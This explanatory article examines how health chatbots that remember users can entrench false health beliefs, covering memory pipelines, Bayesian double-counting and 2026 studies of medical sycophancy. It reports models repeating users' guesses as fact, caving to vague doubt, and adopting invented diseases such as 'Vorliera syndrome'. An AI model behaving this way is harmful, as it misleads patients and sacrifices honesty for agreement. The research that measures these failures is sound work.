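# Health assistants that remember their users, and the risk of entrenching false health beliefs

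## How health assistants remember their users

A consumer health assistant is a chatbot that answers people's questions about their symptoms, test results, medicines and habits. The best-known ones run on large language models, and they increasingly save text about a user after a session ends and use it in later ones. This saved text is the assistant's *memory*. It spares users from repeating themselves. For example, if someone mentions a nut allergy once, the assistant can leave nuts out of a recipe months later. But the assistant can save errors just as easily. People hold many *misconceptions*, which are beliefs about health or their own case that the available evidence contradicts. If a user mentions one in passing, the assistant can repeat it weeks later as an established fact about that user.

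The problem could affect many people. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT in July 2026, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Those figures include people who have memory switched off.

### The products and where their information comes from

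Most of the large products reached the public within about half a year. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) lists Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, in late 2025; Amazon's One Medical Health AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare by January 2026; and Microsoft's Copilot Health in March.

These assistants combine two kinds of information. A *connected record* is data that the assistant syncs from a clinic, a laboratory or a device such as a watch. A *self-report* is information that comes only from what the user tells the assistant. The mix varies by product. Amazon's assistant starts from the medical records of One Medical, Amazon's chain of clinics, and can book appointments there. Copilot Health accepts records and wearable data that users upload, and it still had a waiting list in April 2026. Athni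 compares the products on access, privacy compliance and commercial position, but does not cover what each one keeps from a conversation.

MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health in the US* (2026) reported in January that paying US subscribers could opt in to sharing their movement, sleep and activity data with Claude. For medical records, Claude relies on a company called HealthEx. HLTH (2026), a health-industry events organiser, reported that Claude fetches only the part of a record that a question needs and does not put connected records into its long-term memory. The connector's public listing, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, shows separate tools for different types of data, including medications, laboratory results, allergies and conditions. The commitment on long-term memory does not cover self-reports, such as a remark that a user makes while discussing a record.

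In China, Ant Group's assistant Afu has tens of millions of active users, according to *MedMemoryBench* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Ant. They describe memory as critical infrastructure for such a service because it has to maintain changing patient profiles, medication histories and strict safety limits. They report that in their own deployments, the system often fails to retrieve relevant stored statements and often retrieves irrelevant ones.

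### From a conversation to an answer

A language model does not learn from talking to a user. Its internal parameters are the same after the conversation as before, and what looks like recollection is text that other software has placed in front of the model along with the new question. Let D stand for the user's past dialogues, q for a new question and y for the answer. The process is then

M = Extract(D)

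R = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R)

During *extraction*, the system picks statements out of the conversation and writes them to memory, M. It may later merge, reword or drop some of them. When the user asks something new, the system performs *retrieval*, selecting the stored statements that seem relevant, R. It inserts these into the prompt, the full text that the model receives, and the model, G, writes an answer from the question and the inserted statements. A person's *user profile* is the condensed set of stored statements about them.

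An assistant could instead reread everything each time, which would be y = G(q, D). It would then have the exact words, their dates and its own replies. With a memory in between, the past conversation affects the answer only through M. If two different conversations produce the same stored line, such as one containing a patient's guess and another a neurologist's finding, no later step can distinguish them, however capable the model is.

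Rereading is expensive, though. To test memory systems, Wang and colleagues simulated a year of consultations for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases, at about 100 sessions a patient. The dialogues totaled 20.74 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly a million per patient. Few services could afford to feed that much text to a model for every question. Rereading doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a long-context baseline in their tests also became less accurate when they mixed in unrelated sessions.

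Extraction and retrieval are harder for medical information than for, say, restaurant preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that "diffuse abdominal pain" and "right lower abdominal pain" are worded similarly but lead to very different diagnoses, so a system that matches statements by similarity of meaning can pick the wrong one. People also ask on behalf of relatives. If a user writes that her father has had high blood pressure lately, an extraction step that overlooks the word "father" will record the condition as hers. OpenAI advises people to use a separate account or project for somebody else's health information.

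Real products don't fit the notation exactly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats as well as saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, so it can still use parts of D. But it searches the history only when context seems likely to improve the response, so much still depends on the condensed version.

### ChatGPT's memory, from notes to background synthesis

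When OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, it told reporters that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details such as health unless the user explicitly asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The early system was a list of notes. ChatGPT wrote a note during a conversation when it met a strong cue, typically an instruction to remember something. The notes did not link back to the chats they came from, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned that deleting a chat did not delete its memories.

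The present system instead uses a background process, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), that reads across many conversations and maintains a description of the user without being asked. A first version had supplemented the saved notes since April 2025. The new one is meant to fix the notes' tendency to go out of date. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI judges the result by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. These criteria are sensible, but none of them measures whether a remembered statement was true when it was saved.

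Memory can make a health assistant's advice more useful. Axios reports that a user named Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT, which had access to earlier laboratory results, proposed a fifth, and the nurse agreed. One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates the benefit companies are seeking. It also involved laboratory results, which are more reliable to remember than opinions.

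### How ChatGPT Health handles memories, records and permission

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 7, 2026) announced Health, a separate space within ChatGPT with its own chats, files and memories. It was open at first to a small group of early users. Health conversations could draw on context from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, but ordinary chats could not draw on anything from Health.

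OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on July 23, reports that more than 70% of health-related conversations among early users with access took place outside the dedicated space. Fierce Healthcare quotes a member of the product team as telling reporters that it was more than 70% of users, which is a different quantity. The figure comes from the company and covers people who had volunteered for a waiting list. Still, OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since health questions come up while people plan meals or weekends. The January design therefore protected less than it seemed to, because a belief about a drug that a user voiced in an ordinary chat was never kept separate and could pass from there into Health.

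The July release, for US users, ended the separation. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, and the Health tab is for managing accounts and viewing trends. People who had the earlier version keep their old chats in a project whose memories stay inside it, and anyone can set up a similar separation by creating a project with project-only memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records a further extension on November 19 to Android, the desktop app and "dots", always-on agents that keep working on tasks between conversations. A dot with access to Health can suggest another time for a workout or send a reminder about preventive care, so health information may now come up without the user asking.

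OpenAI has also loosened its rules on using connected data. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used this data in a reply. Since September 14, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting. Unless the user has changed that setting, ChatGPT uses the data when relevant and asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing it to someone. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already turned the prompts off. Neither default applied to remembered self-reports, because the prompt covered only connected data and a separate setting controls memory. The November version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that, depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to connected data to improve its models, which it had ruled out in July.

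The contents of memory matter most for misconceptions. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that conversations which use Health can create memories when memory is on, but that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data. In its harmless example, a user mentions wanting to sleep better because of an early work schedule, and ChatGPT remembers the goal. The rule makes sense as a privacy measure, but it means that a laboratory value enters memory only if somebody mentions it in conversation, whereas a user's opinion of that value is already part of the conversation. Memory is therefore weighted towards self-report, and the records that might contradict a self-report are retrieved separately, if ChatGPT consults them for that question at all.

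Besides memory, the profile has lists of active conditions, current medications and family history, which combine information from medical records with information from the user. Users can confirm what their records contain, mark a medicine as no longer current or add something missing, and they can ask ChatGPT to make these changes in conversation. ChatGPT then shows a confirmation, but it cannot alter the clinic's own record. Being able to correct the profile is useful because clinic lists are often out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a medication that stays listed after the patient has stopped taking it. But OpenAI does not mention any check by a clinician on these changes, or any label that distinguishes entries typed by the user from those supplied by a hospital.

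When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but information already in the conversation history stays until the user deletes those conversations. OpenAI's January help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, gave the same warning about memories. A user who disconnects a clinic may therefore have an assistant that keeps her description of her illness but not the clinic's.

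### One belief, followed through the pipeline

Marian, an invented 62-year-old user, started taking a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) in January. On March 3 she types, "I think my statin is causing my memory loss, or maybe it's that I've slept badly since my shifts changed." Suppose her memory loss comes from bad sleep and has nothing to do with the statin. The assistant rightly replies that the timing alone does not point to the drug, that poor sleep is more likely to be the cause, and that she should talk to her doctor before stopping anything. A reply like this, which tells a user that a belief is wrong and why, is a *correction*.

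An extraction step might write any of the following lines from the exchange. They are illustrations and not the output of any product.

| Stored line | What survives of the conversation |
|---|---|
| User's statin causes memory loss. | The claim |
| User believes her statin causes memory loss. | The claim and whose it is |
| On March 3, 2026, user suspected her statin of causing memory loss, or else poor sleep since a shift change. Assistant thought sleep likelier and advised seeing her doctor. No clinician has assessed it. | The claim, the speaker, the doubt, the date, the other explanation and the correction |

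Unlike the others, the last line includes *provenance*, which is who said a thing, when, and on what basis. The short lines take less space to store and are easier to search. They also fit the task as designers usually frame it, which is to collect facts about the user. An extraction step built for that task could easily skip the assistant's reply, because it is not a fact about Marian, and drop her "I think" as padding.

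Storage adds another problem because Marian's belief has no end date. A background process can work out that a July trip to Singapore is over by August, but the line "User's statin causes memory loss" doesn't show that it is six months old, that she said it at the end of a week of bad nights, or that it was ever in dispute.

In September she asks ChatGPT to help her prepare for a check-up: "Which of my medicines should I bring up with the doctor?" She does not mention her memory. Retrieval finds the line about the statin because it concerns a medicine, but it may well miss a separate line about early shifts and poor sleep. The rival explanation can therefore be lost at this step even if the extraction step saved it accurately.

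The software then inserts the retrieved lines into the prompt, where the statin line may sit between Marian's penicillin allergy and her dose of blood-pressure tablets. The lines look alike, even though the allergy came from a hospital and the statin line from a guess she made when tired. Using these lines, the model writes that her statin affects her memory, so she should raise that first. The reply confidently repeats Marian's own suspicion without her "maybe". Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as *sycophancy*. When the agreement comes from a stored belief that the current question does not mention, as it does here, it is called *memory-induced sycophancy*.

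The record of past dialogue, D, now includes q and the answer y. The next round of extraction uses this larger record and may find a conversation in which the assistant itself treats the side effect as settled.

The formal lists can make the belief look more established. Suppose Marian stops taking the tablets and tells ChatGPT to update her current medications. The change is accurate, but the list has no obvious place for her reason. If she also asks it to add "statin-induced memory loss" to her active conditions, her guess will look like a diagnosis. Her clinic's record will still show a statin prescription and no such condition.

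Marian can tell ChatGPT that a memory is wrong, edit its summary of what it remembers, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes the statement come up less often without deleting its source. For full removal, OpenAI advises deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared, then checking the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. The summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources beneath a reply may not include everything that shaped it. The larger difficulty is that these controls all rely on Marian, who holds the belief. She would notice if the assistant had her age wrong, but a line stating that her statin harms her memory looks correct to her, so she has no reason to change it.

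### Entrenchment in the profile and in the person

*Entrenchment* means that a misconception becomes harder to correct, which in Marian's case could happen both in her profile and in her own mind. The assistant could store her remark as a line in her profile, repeat the belief in later answers, and perhaps add it to a list of conditions, so that removing any one copy leaves the others. Marian may also grow surer that the drug is at fault and less willing to hear otherwise.

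Each can occur without the other. A pharmacist might talk Marian out of the idea, but ChatGPT, with no access to that conversation, would go on planning around a side effect she no longer believes in. Or she might delete the memory and remain just as convinced. They can also reinforce each other if hearing the belief repeated makes her surer of it and so more likely to mention it, which gives the extraction step more to store.

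They also require different evidence. An engineer can study the profile by planting a false belief in an assistant's memory, correcting it, and checking how the model answers the next hundred questions. To learn whether Marian herself has become more certain, or has gone back to taking the tablets, researchers have to study people.

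## Theory: what a remembered statement is evidence of

When Marian typed that her statin might be causing her memory loss, she was reporting that her memory had got worse and that she had recently started a new tablet, and she suspected a link. She was well placed to know about her memory and her tablets, but not whether one was affecting the other. The stored line "User's statin causes memory loss" treats her suspicion as being as reliable as her observations. How much an assistant should conclude from such a line depends on what kind of statement it came from and whether the assistant has already counted it as evidence.

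### Six kinds of statement

Most of what people tell a health assistant about themselves falls into one of these kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it is good evidence of | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present symptom | "My head aches." | What the user feels now | Within hours or days |
| Past event | "I fainted last spring." | That something like it happened, less so how bad it was | The event is fixed, but memory of it has often shifted before the user types it |
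| Reported diagnosis or test value | "I have diabetes." "My cholesterol was 240 in May." | What a clinician or laboratory found | A lifelong disease hardly ages; a test value lasts until treatment or habits change |
| Theory about the cause of one's own illness | "My statin is causing my memory loss." | The symptom and its timing; only weakly the cause | Until new evidence arrives or the user thinks again |
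| General medical belief | "Statins damage the brain." | That the user holds it | Its truth does not depend on the user, who may drop it at any time |
| Preference | "I'd rather not take tablets." | What the user wants | Until the user's mind or health changes |

People are the best source on their own pain, but mainly on the day they describe it. *Accuracy of retrospective pain measurement in patients with chronic pain* compared the diaries of 94 inpatients at a German pain centre with their recollections of the previous seven days. They recalled more pain than they had recorded, and their pain while filling in the questionnaire was closer to the diary average than the average they recalled. Recall over longer periods has the same problem. In *Symptom severity and exacerbation frequency in medically treated patients with acromegaly*, patients with this rare hormone disorder looked back over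 three months and gave "average" scores that only 8% to 22% of their daily entries had reached. Their recollections were closer to their worst days. So if a user says her headaches have been terrible since spring, an assistant that stores this as their usual severity has probably overstated it.

Few people also report that a symptom, such as a headache, has gone. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested models that were instructed to keep earlier memory entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. According to the paper, this rule mirrors a bias towards keeping entries in deployed systems. Under such a rule, a headache reported in March could stay in the user's profile for years.

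Reported diagnoses are more reliable, but for some conditions the lack of a report is weak evidence that the user is healthy. *The agreement between chronic diseases reported by patients and derived from administrative data* covers more than 676,000 patients having joint replacements. Among patients whose administrative data did not show a given condition, at least 90% also did not report it. Of the patients whose data showed diabetes, 87.5% reported it, but only 18.8% of those whose data showed kidney disease did. An assistant can therefore usually believe a user who says she has diabetes, but it should not infer that her kidneys are healthy because her profile doesn't mention kidney disease.

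People can fail to report a condition that is defined by a measured level, or report one they don't have. In a community study in Xi'an, *Consistency between self-reported disease diagnosis and clinical assessment*, 84% of people with high uric acid did not report it, while about a third of those without high blood lipids said they had them. *Challenges of self-reported medical conditions and electronic medical records* cites earlier studies that attribute disagreement between self-reports and records to poor communication between doctors and patients, because agreement tends to be higher for diseases with clear diagnostic criteria.

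Medical records can be wrong too. *Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records* found that positive agreement between US veterans' reports and their Veterans Health Administration records ranged from 6.4% for less common forms of hepatitis to 56.3% for high blood pressure. For most conditions, adding a second set of records improved positive agreement or left it unchanged, which suggests that some apparent mistakes in the veterans' reports were diagnoses missing from the first set.

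Marian's theory about her statin is harder to weigh because people can't observe a cause the way they notice a headache. Lay judgement still has some value as evidence. In *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, 91% of severely ill children had parents who reported moderate to high worry. Parents identified only 49% of these children when asked whether something was seriously wrong, a question closer to diagnosis. Worry was the more sensitive signal, but these figures don't show how many parents of mildly ill children were just as worried.

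Users have no private information about whether a general medical belief is true. If Marian says that statins damage the brain, her statement makes it hardly more likely that they do, but it is excellent evidence that she believes it, and an assistant needs to know this to explain the drug to her. Models have had trouble distinguishing what a user believes from what is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study which found that models may fail to acknowledge that a user holds a belief when the belief is false. The study goes back to a preprint by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), *Belief in the Machine*, so the models it tested are now old.

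### Bayes' rule, and counting one report five times

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a statement should change the probability of a claim. Its odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the user is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the statement doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

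Some of the studies above allow a rough estimate of this ratio. For diabetes in the joint-replacement data, it is roughly 9 or more, because 87.5% of patients with the disease reported it and fewer than 10% of the others did. Self-diagnosis can be much weaker evidence. The systematic review *Accuracy of self-diagnosis in conditions commonly managed in primary care* includes a study of a military self-testing kit in which self-diagnosis correctly identified 18% of vaginal yeast infections and wrongly flagged 11% of people without one, a ratio of about 1.6.

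Suppose, for illustration, that before Marian said anything, the chance that her statin was affecting her memory was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that she is three times more likely to voice her suspicion if it is correct than if it is wrong. Her remark then raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The assistant should take her suspicion more seriously than before but still think it is probably wrong.

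Suppose that by September the remark appears five times in what the assistant retrieves: the original line, a second mention by Marian, a background summary, an entry in her list of conditions and an old reply that relied on the line. An assistant that treats these as five independent reports multiplies the odds by three each time. The probability rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and then about 96%, although nobody has learned anything about the statin since March.

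The mistake is in the likelihood ratio for the repeats. Marian repeats the statement because she still believes it, so once she has said it, she is about as likely to say it again whether or not it is true. The ratio for her second mention is therefore close to 1, and the ratio for the assistant's own copies is exactly 1. After five appearances, the correct probability is still about 25%.

A new test, by contrast, adds evidence. Marian's doctor could have her alternate between the statin and a dummy pill without knowing which she is taking. Suppose her memory scores are the same in both periods, and that this result is nine times likelier if the statin is harmless. The odds that the statin is affecting her memory then fall from 1:3 to 1:27, and the probability from 25% to under 4%. An assistant that had counted her remark five times would start from odds of 27:1 and, after the same result,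 still put the probability at 75%. Double counting therefore makes a false belief in the profile harder to correct with new evidence.

Real assistants don't normally calculate like this, but researchers can ask a model for its probabilities and check whether they fit together. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that a user's opinion is evidence, so a model that shifts after hearing it is not necessarily being sycophantic. They compare how far the model's answer shifts when the user holds the opinion with how far it shifts when an unnamed third party does, and treat the extra shift as sycophancy. They found such shifts in forecasts of conversations and in judgements about morality and cultural norms. The comparison would suit Marian's general beliefs about statins, on which she knows no more than a stranger, but not her symptoms, on which a good assistant should give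 her word more weight than a stranger's.

### What a past correction is evidence of

The assistant's reply of March 3, that poor sleep was the more likely cause, is also a remembered statement. Rereading it in September gives the assistant no new evidence about Marian's memory. The reply is only as good as the reasons behind it, and an assistant that grew more certain each time it retrieved its own correction would also be double counting, this time in favor of the correction. Marian's response to the reply, however, may provide new information about her.

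She might have replied to the correction with "OK, that makes sense." This is evidence that she has dropped the belief, though people also say it to be polite or to end a conversation. If 80% of persuaded users and 40% of unpersuaded ones would say it (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 50% chance that she was persuaded rises to 67%. That estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because she may read the same claim about statins next week.

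If she ignored the correction and asked about dinner, the ratio is near 1, because people change the subject when they are persuaded, when they are annoyed, and when they didn't read to the end. The assistant has a record that she held the belief on March 3, but little evidence about it since then. It should not record that the matter is settled or that she refuses to listen.

A rejection with a reason is the most informative response. It shows that Marian still holds the belief, and the reason may be evidence about whether the belief is true. "I stopped for three weeks, it cleared up, and it came back when I restarted" is a new observation with a likelihood ratio above 1, even if her shifts might also have changed in those weeks. "My sister says the same" adds much less, especially if the sister heard it from Marian. An extraction step that records only "User disagrees" loses the reason,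 which could show that the assistant was mistaken.

### Models of a user and an agreeable assistant

So far, Marian's confidence has stayed fixed while the assistant misjudged it. Several research groups have modelled what happens when the user and the assistant influence each other. Most set out to explain delusions among heavy chatbot users, which are far more extreme than a mistaken idea about a tablet.

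Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe the loop in words. A chatbot trained on the ratings of people who like agreement validates a user's belief. The user becomes surer and puts more of that belief into the text that shapes the next reply. They mention external memory as another way information about the user reaches the chatbot. To illustrate the loop, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message. But the simulation had no human users, the chatbot was instructed to adopt particular personas, and nothing carried over between conversations. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that their title is more figurative than accurate, because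 *folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether careful thinkers can also get caught in such a loop, using a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She starts with a 50% belief in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, it gives whichever reply best supports her stated opinion, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes every reply is impartial.

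Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations. Restricting the bot to true facts reduced the rate but did not eliminate the effect, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the bot might be sycophantic also helped, but she remained at higher risk at moderate levels of π, where the flattery was harder to detect.

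Chandra and colleagues modelled a bot without memory, but their numbers are enough to work out part of memory's effect. In their version, an undecided user voices the true opinion half of the time and gets support for it, so on average she drifts towards the truth at any π below 1. If the bot instead always agreed with a false opinion it stored in the first session, each reply would support the falsehood with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than half once π exceeds 1/6. For a bot limited to true facts, the probability would be 0.64π + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than half once π exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. Above these levels, the user would drift towards the falsehood on average, whatever she now says. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that put π at 50% to 70%. If the stored opinion happened to be true, it would protect her in the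 same way.

Real assistants differ from the model in other ways, some of them reassuring. They can explain why a belief is wrong, whereas the simulated bot offers only one fact at a time. They may also agree with users less readily about well-known medical myths than about matters of taste. Real users also get information from other sources, such as pharmacists.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closest to describing the double-counting problem. In its model, a user states a hypothesis, and the assistant supplies examples that fit it instead of examples drawn from the world at large. The user counts each example as independent evidence, which is circular because the examples depend on what she already thought. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users does not change, while each user grows more confident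 in the hypothesis she stated. Marian would make the same mistake if she asked about statins and memory, received three anecdotes that matched her suspicion, and counted each as new evidence.

They also asked 557 people to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among those who received random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it, against 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 in the GPT-5.1 group. The evidence on discovery is mixed, however, because deliberately confirming and deliberately disconfirming examples did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. The task was also a three-round puzzle in which participants had nothing at stake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes from its own evidence that people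 should worry less about AI as a source of confirmatory feedback, so how strongly real people respond is still in dispute.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, ask when a belief begins to sustain itself. They track H, the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the false view. For a user with no initial leaning, their equation is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

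Here r is the rate at which the user, left alone, switches between the two views, and a, the strength of the feedback, is the assistant's tendency to echo her multiplied by her fondness for flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision. When a is below 2r, this pull is stronger than the feedback, and small leanings fade. Above 2r, a small leaning in either direction grows until it settles at a confident belief, which only strong outside evidence can reverse. The threshold is a useful idea, but Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate a or r from any real user. Their feedback also depends on the user's current conviction, so it weakens as she becomes less convinced. Feedback from a stored statement would depend on how convinced she was when the assistant saved it, and would continue to reinforce the belief after her doubts had grown.

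Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model of this general kind to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely, and this effect fades at a rate estimated from the data. A version in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted much better than one in which it only echoed the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved in less than one turn. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, with a half-life of about two and a half turns.

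If that finding carries over to health assistants, memory could matter more because it keeps the assistant consistent with its earlier answers than because it encourages flattery. With a half-life of a few turns, a single message loses its influence within a conversation, but an old answer saved to a profile can return at full strength months later. The evidence is limited, however. The 19 people had severe episodes and had volunteered their logs to a study of chatbot harms, and the order of messages cannot prove that one caused another. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only messages that endorsed a delusion, so it is unknown how much a correction would have slowed the loop.

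## Experiments on a single consultation: how a patient's belief moves the model's advice

The mathematical models of spiralling belief all depend on how readily an assistant gives way to its user. In 2026 several research groups measured this for medical questions, within one conversation and without any memory, and found rates from under 3% to over 95%. Much of that variation comes from which AI models they tested and how the patient expresses the belief, especially whether she mentions it once or keeps objecting.

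### Same symptoms, different beliefs

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, held the clinical facts fixed and varied only what the patient believed. They took 1,391 cases, 527 from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 864 from longer case reports, and rewrote each in the first person. One language model played the patient and presented the case. The model under test played the clinician and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. Over three more turns, the patient argued for a diagnosis of their own without adding symptoms or test results, and the clinician model updated its list each time.

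The patient's belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close alternative (one of the wrong answer options that came with the case), a real but unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that does not exist. Seven of the nine clinician models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were the free models behind the most widely used consumer chatbots.

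After three turns, the model ranked the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where it was a close alternative. These figures exclude the organ beliefs, because an organ is not a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 10.7% of the close alternatives and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted 15.7%. In a further 19.5% of all conversations, the model switched to a diagnosis that was neither its own original first choice nor the patient's. A test that checked only for agreement with the patient would therefore miss almost half of the changes.

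Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, adopted an invented disease in half of its conversations, though such diseases ought to be the easiest to reject. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. In one of Gemma's conversations, a 60-year-old who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described breathlessness and his X-ray findings. Gemma correctly ranked silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, as the most likely diagnosis. The patient, frightened by the word, asked whether he could have "Vorliera syndrome", a name the researchers had made up. Gemma moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list, with the name of a real lung condition in brackets after it. One turn later, it gave Vorliera syndrome the highest confidence rating.

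The patient's manner also affected how often models adopted the patient's belief. Manoranjan and colleagues wrote four characters: one who had read alarming things online, one who could not face the model's diagnosis, one who quoted other chatbots, and one who claimed a rare disease after years of dismissal by doctors. Models adopted the last character's belief in 43.0% of conversations on average, ranging from 9.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.1% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The averages for the other three characters were between 12.6% and 21.9%. Part of this gap might be reasonable, because a patient who says that doctors keep offering common diagnoses implies that those diagnoses did not help. This is a kind of medical history, which the instructions forbade the patient model to add, but it does not justify diagnosing an invented disease.

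Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical material) made models steadier. MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B share a base model, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of this training. When presented with a close alternative diagnosis, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma in 79.2%. On the exam questions, the same pressure cut Gemma's accuracy from 40.2% to 8.1% and MedGemma's from 46.4% to 29.4%. MedGemma still adopted invented diseases about a quarter of the time. Size predicted steadiness less reliably, since Qwen3.5-9B kept its diagnosis more often than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Even the most accurate of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 60.3% to 48.9% accuracy.

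### Why the patient who merely disagrees matters

Two characters served as controls and had no diagnosis to promote. One accepted the assessment and asked practical questions. The other expressed vague doubt ("Are you sure?") but gave no alternative, source or reason. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis had changed by the end of the consultation.

| Clinician model | Patient asks practical questions | Patient doubts, names nothing | Patient argues for a close alternative |
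|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.8% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |

Across all nine models, the diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations in which the patient expressed doubt without naming another disease. Most models changed their diagnosis more often in this control than when the patient proposed a disease, so the changes in the last column are not clear evidence that the patient's suggestion persuaded the model. Perhaps the model can check a named disease against the symptoms and reject it, but can only reconsider its own answer when the patient names no alternative. GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its diagnosis in a fifth of conversations in which the patient only asked practical questions.

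This limits what we can predict from the results about assistants that remember their users. The line in Marian's profile that her statin harms her memory is a claim about cause, but it doesn't contradict anything the assistant has said. The nearest equivalent in a single conversation is a belief that the user mentions in her first message.

For eight of the nine models, at least 70% of the eventual changes had happened by the patient's first objection. The models' stated confidence offered little protection against these changes, since they rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5. Manoranjan and colleagues also estimated the certainty of six open-weight models from the probabilities they assigned to each diagnosis. When the patient merely expressed doubt, these models abandoned 75.3% of the diagnoses they were least sure of and 46.0% of those they were most sure of.

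### Mentioning a belief and pressing it

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) presented the same false claims either in the user's opening question or as a challenge to an answer the model had already given. The study used 500 consumer health questions and five open-weight models. Crossing the timing of the claim with the user's claimed profession, the evidence cited, and whether the prompt contained the verified answer gave 48 conditions and 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of trials when it came in the opening question and in 6.99% when it came as a challenge. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the second covers only trials in which the first answer was correct. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) had found the opposite order, so the direction of the effect may depend on the models and the wording.

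Citing several fake sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in an opening question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% in a challenge. One possible explanation is that two of the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's evidence when they had already answered. Including the verified answer in the prompt cut the rate from 3.73% to 1.34% for opening questions, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% for challenges. When challenging an answer, users who said they were physicians had 2.62 times the odds of success of laypeople.

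The subject of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk had a rate of 16.6%, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. A test with more of these questions would therefore make every model look worse.

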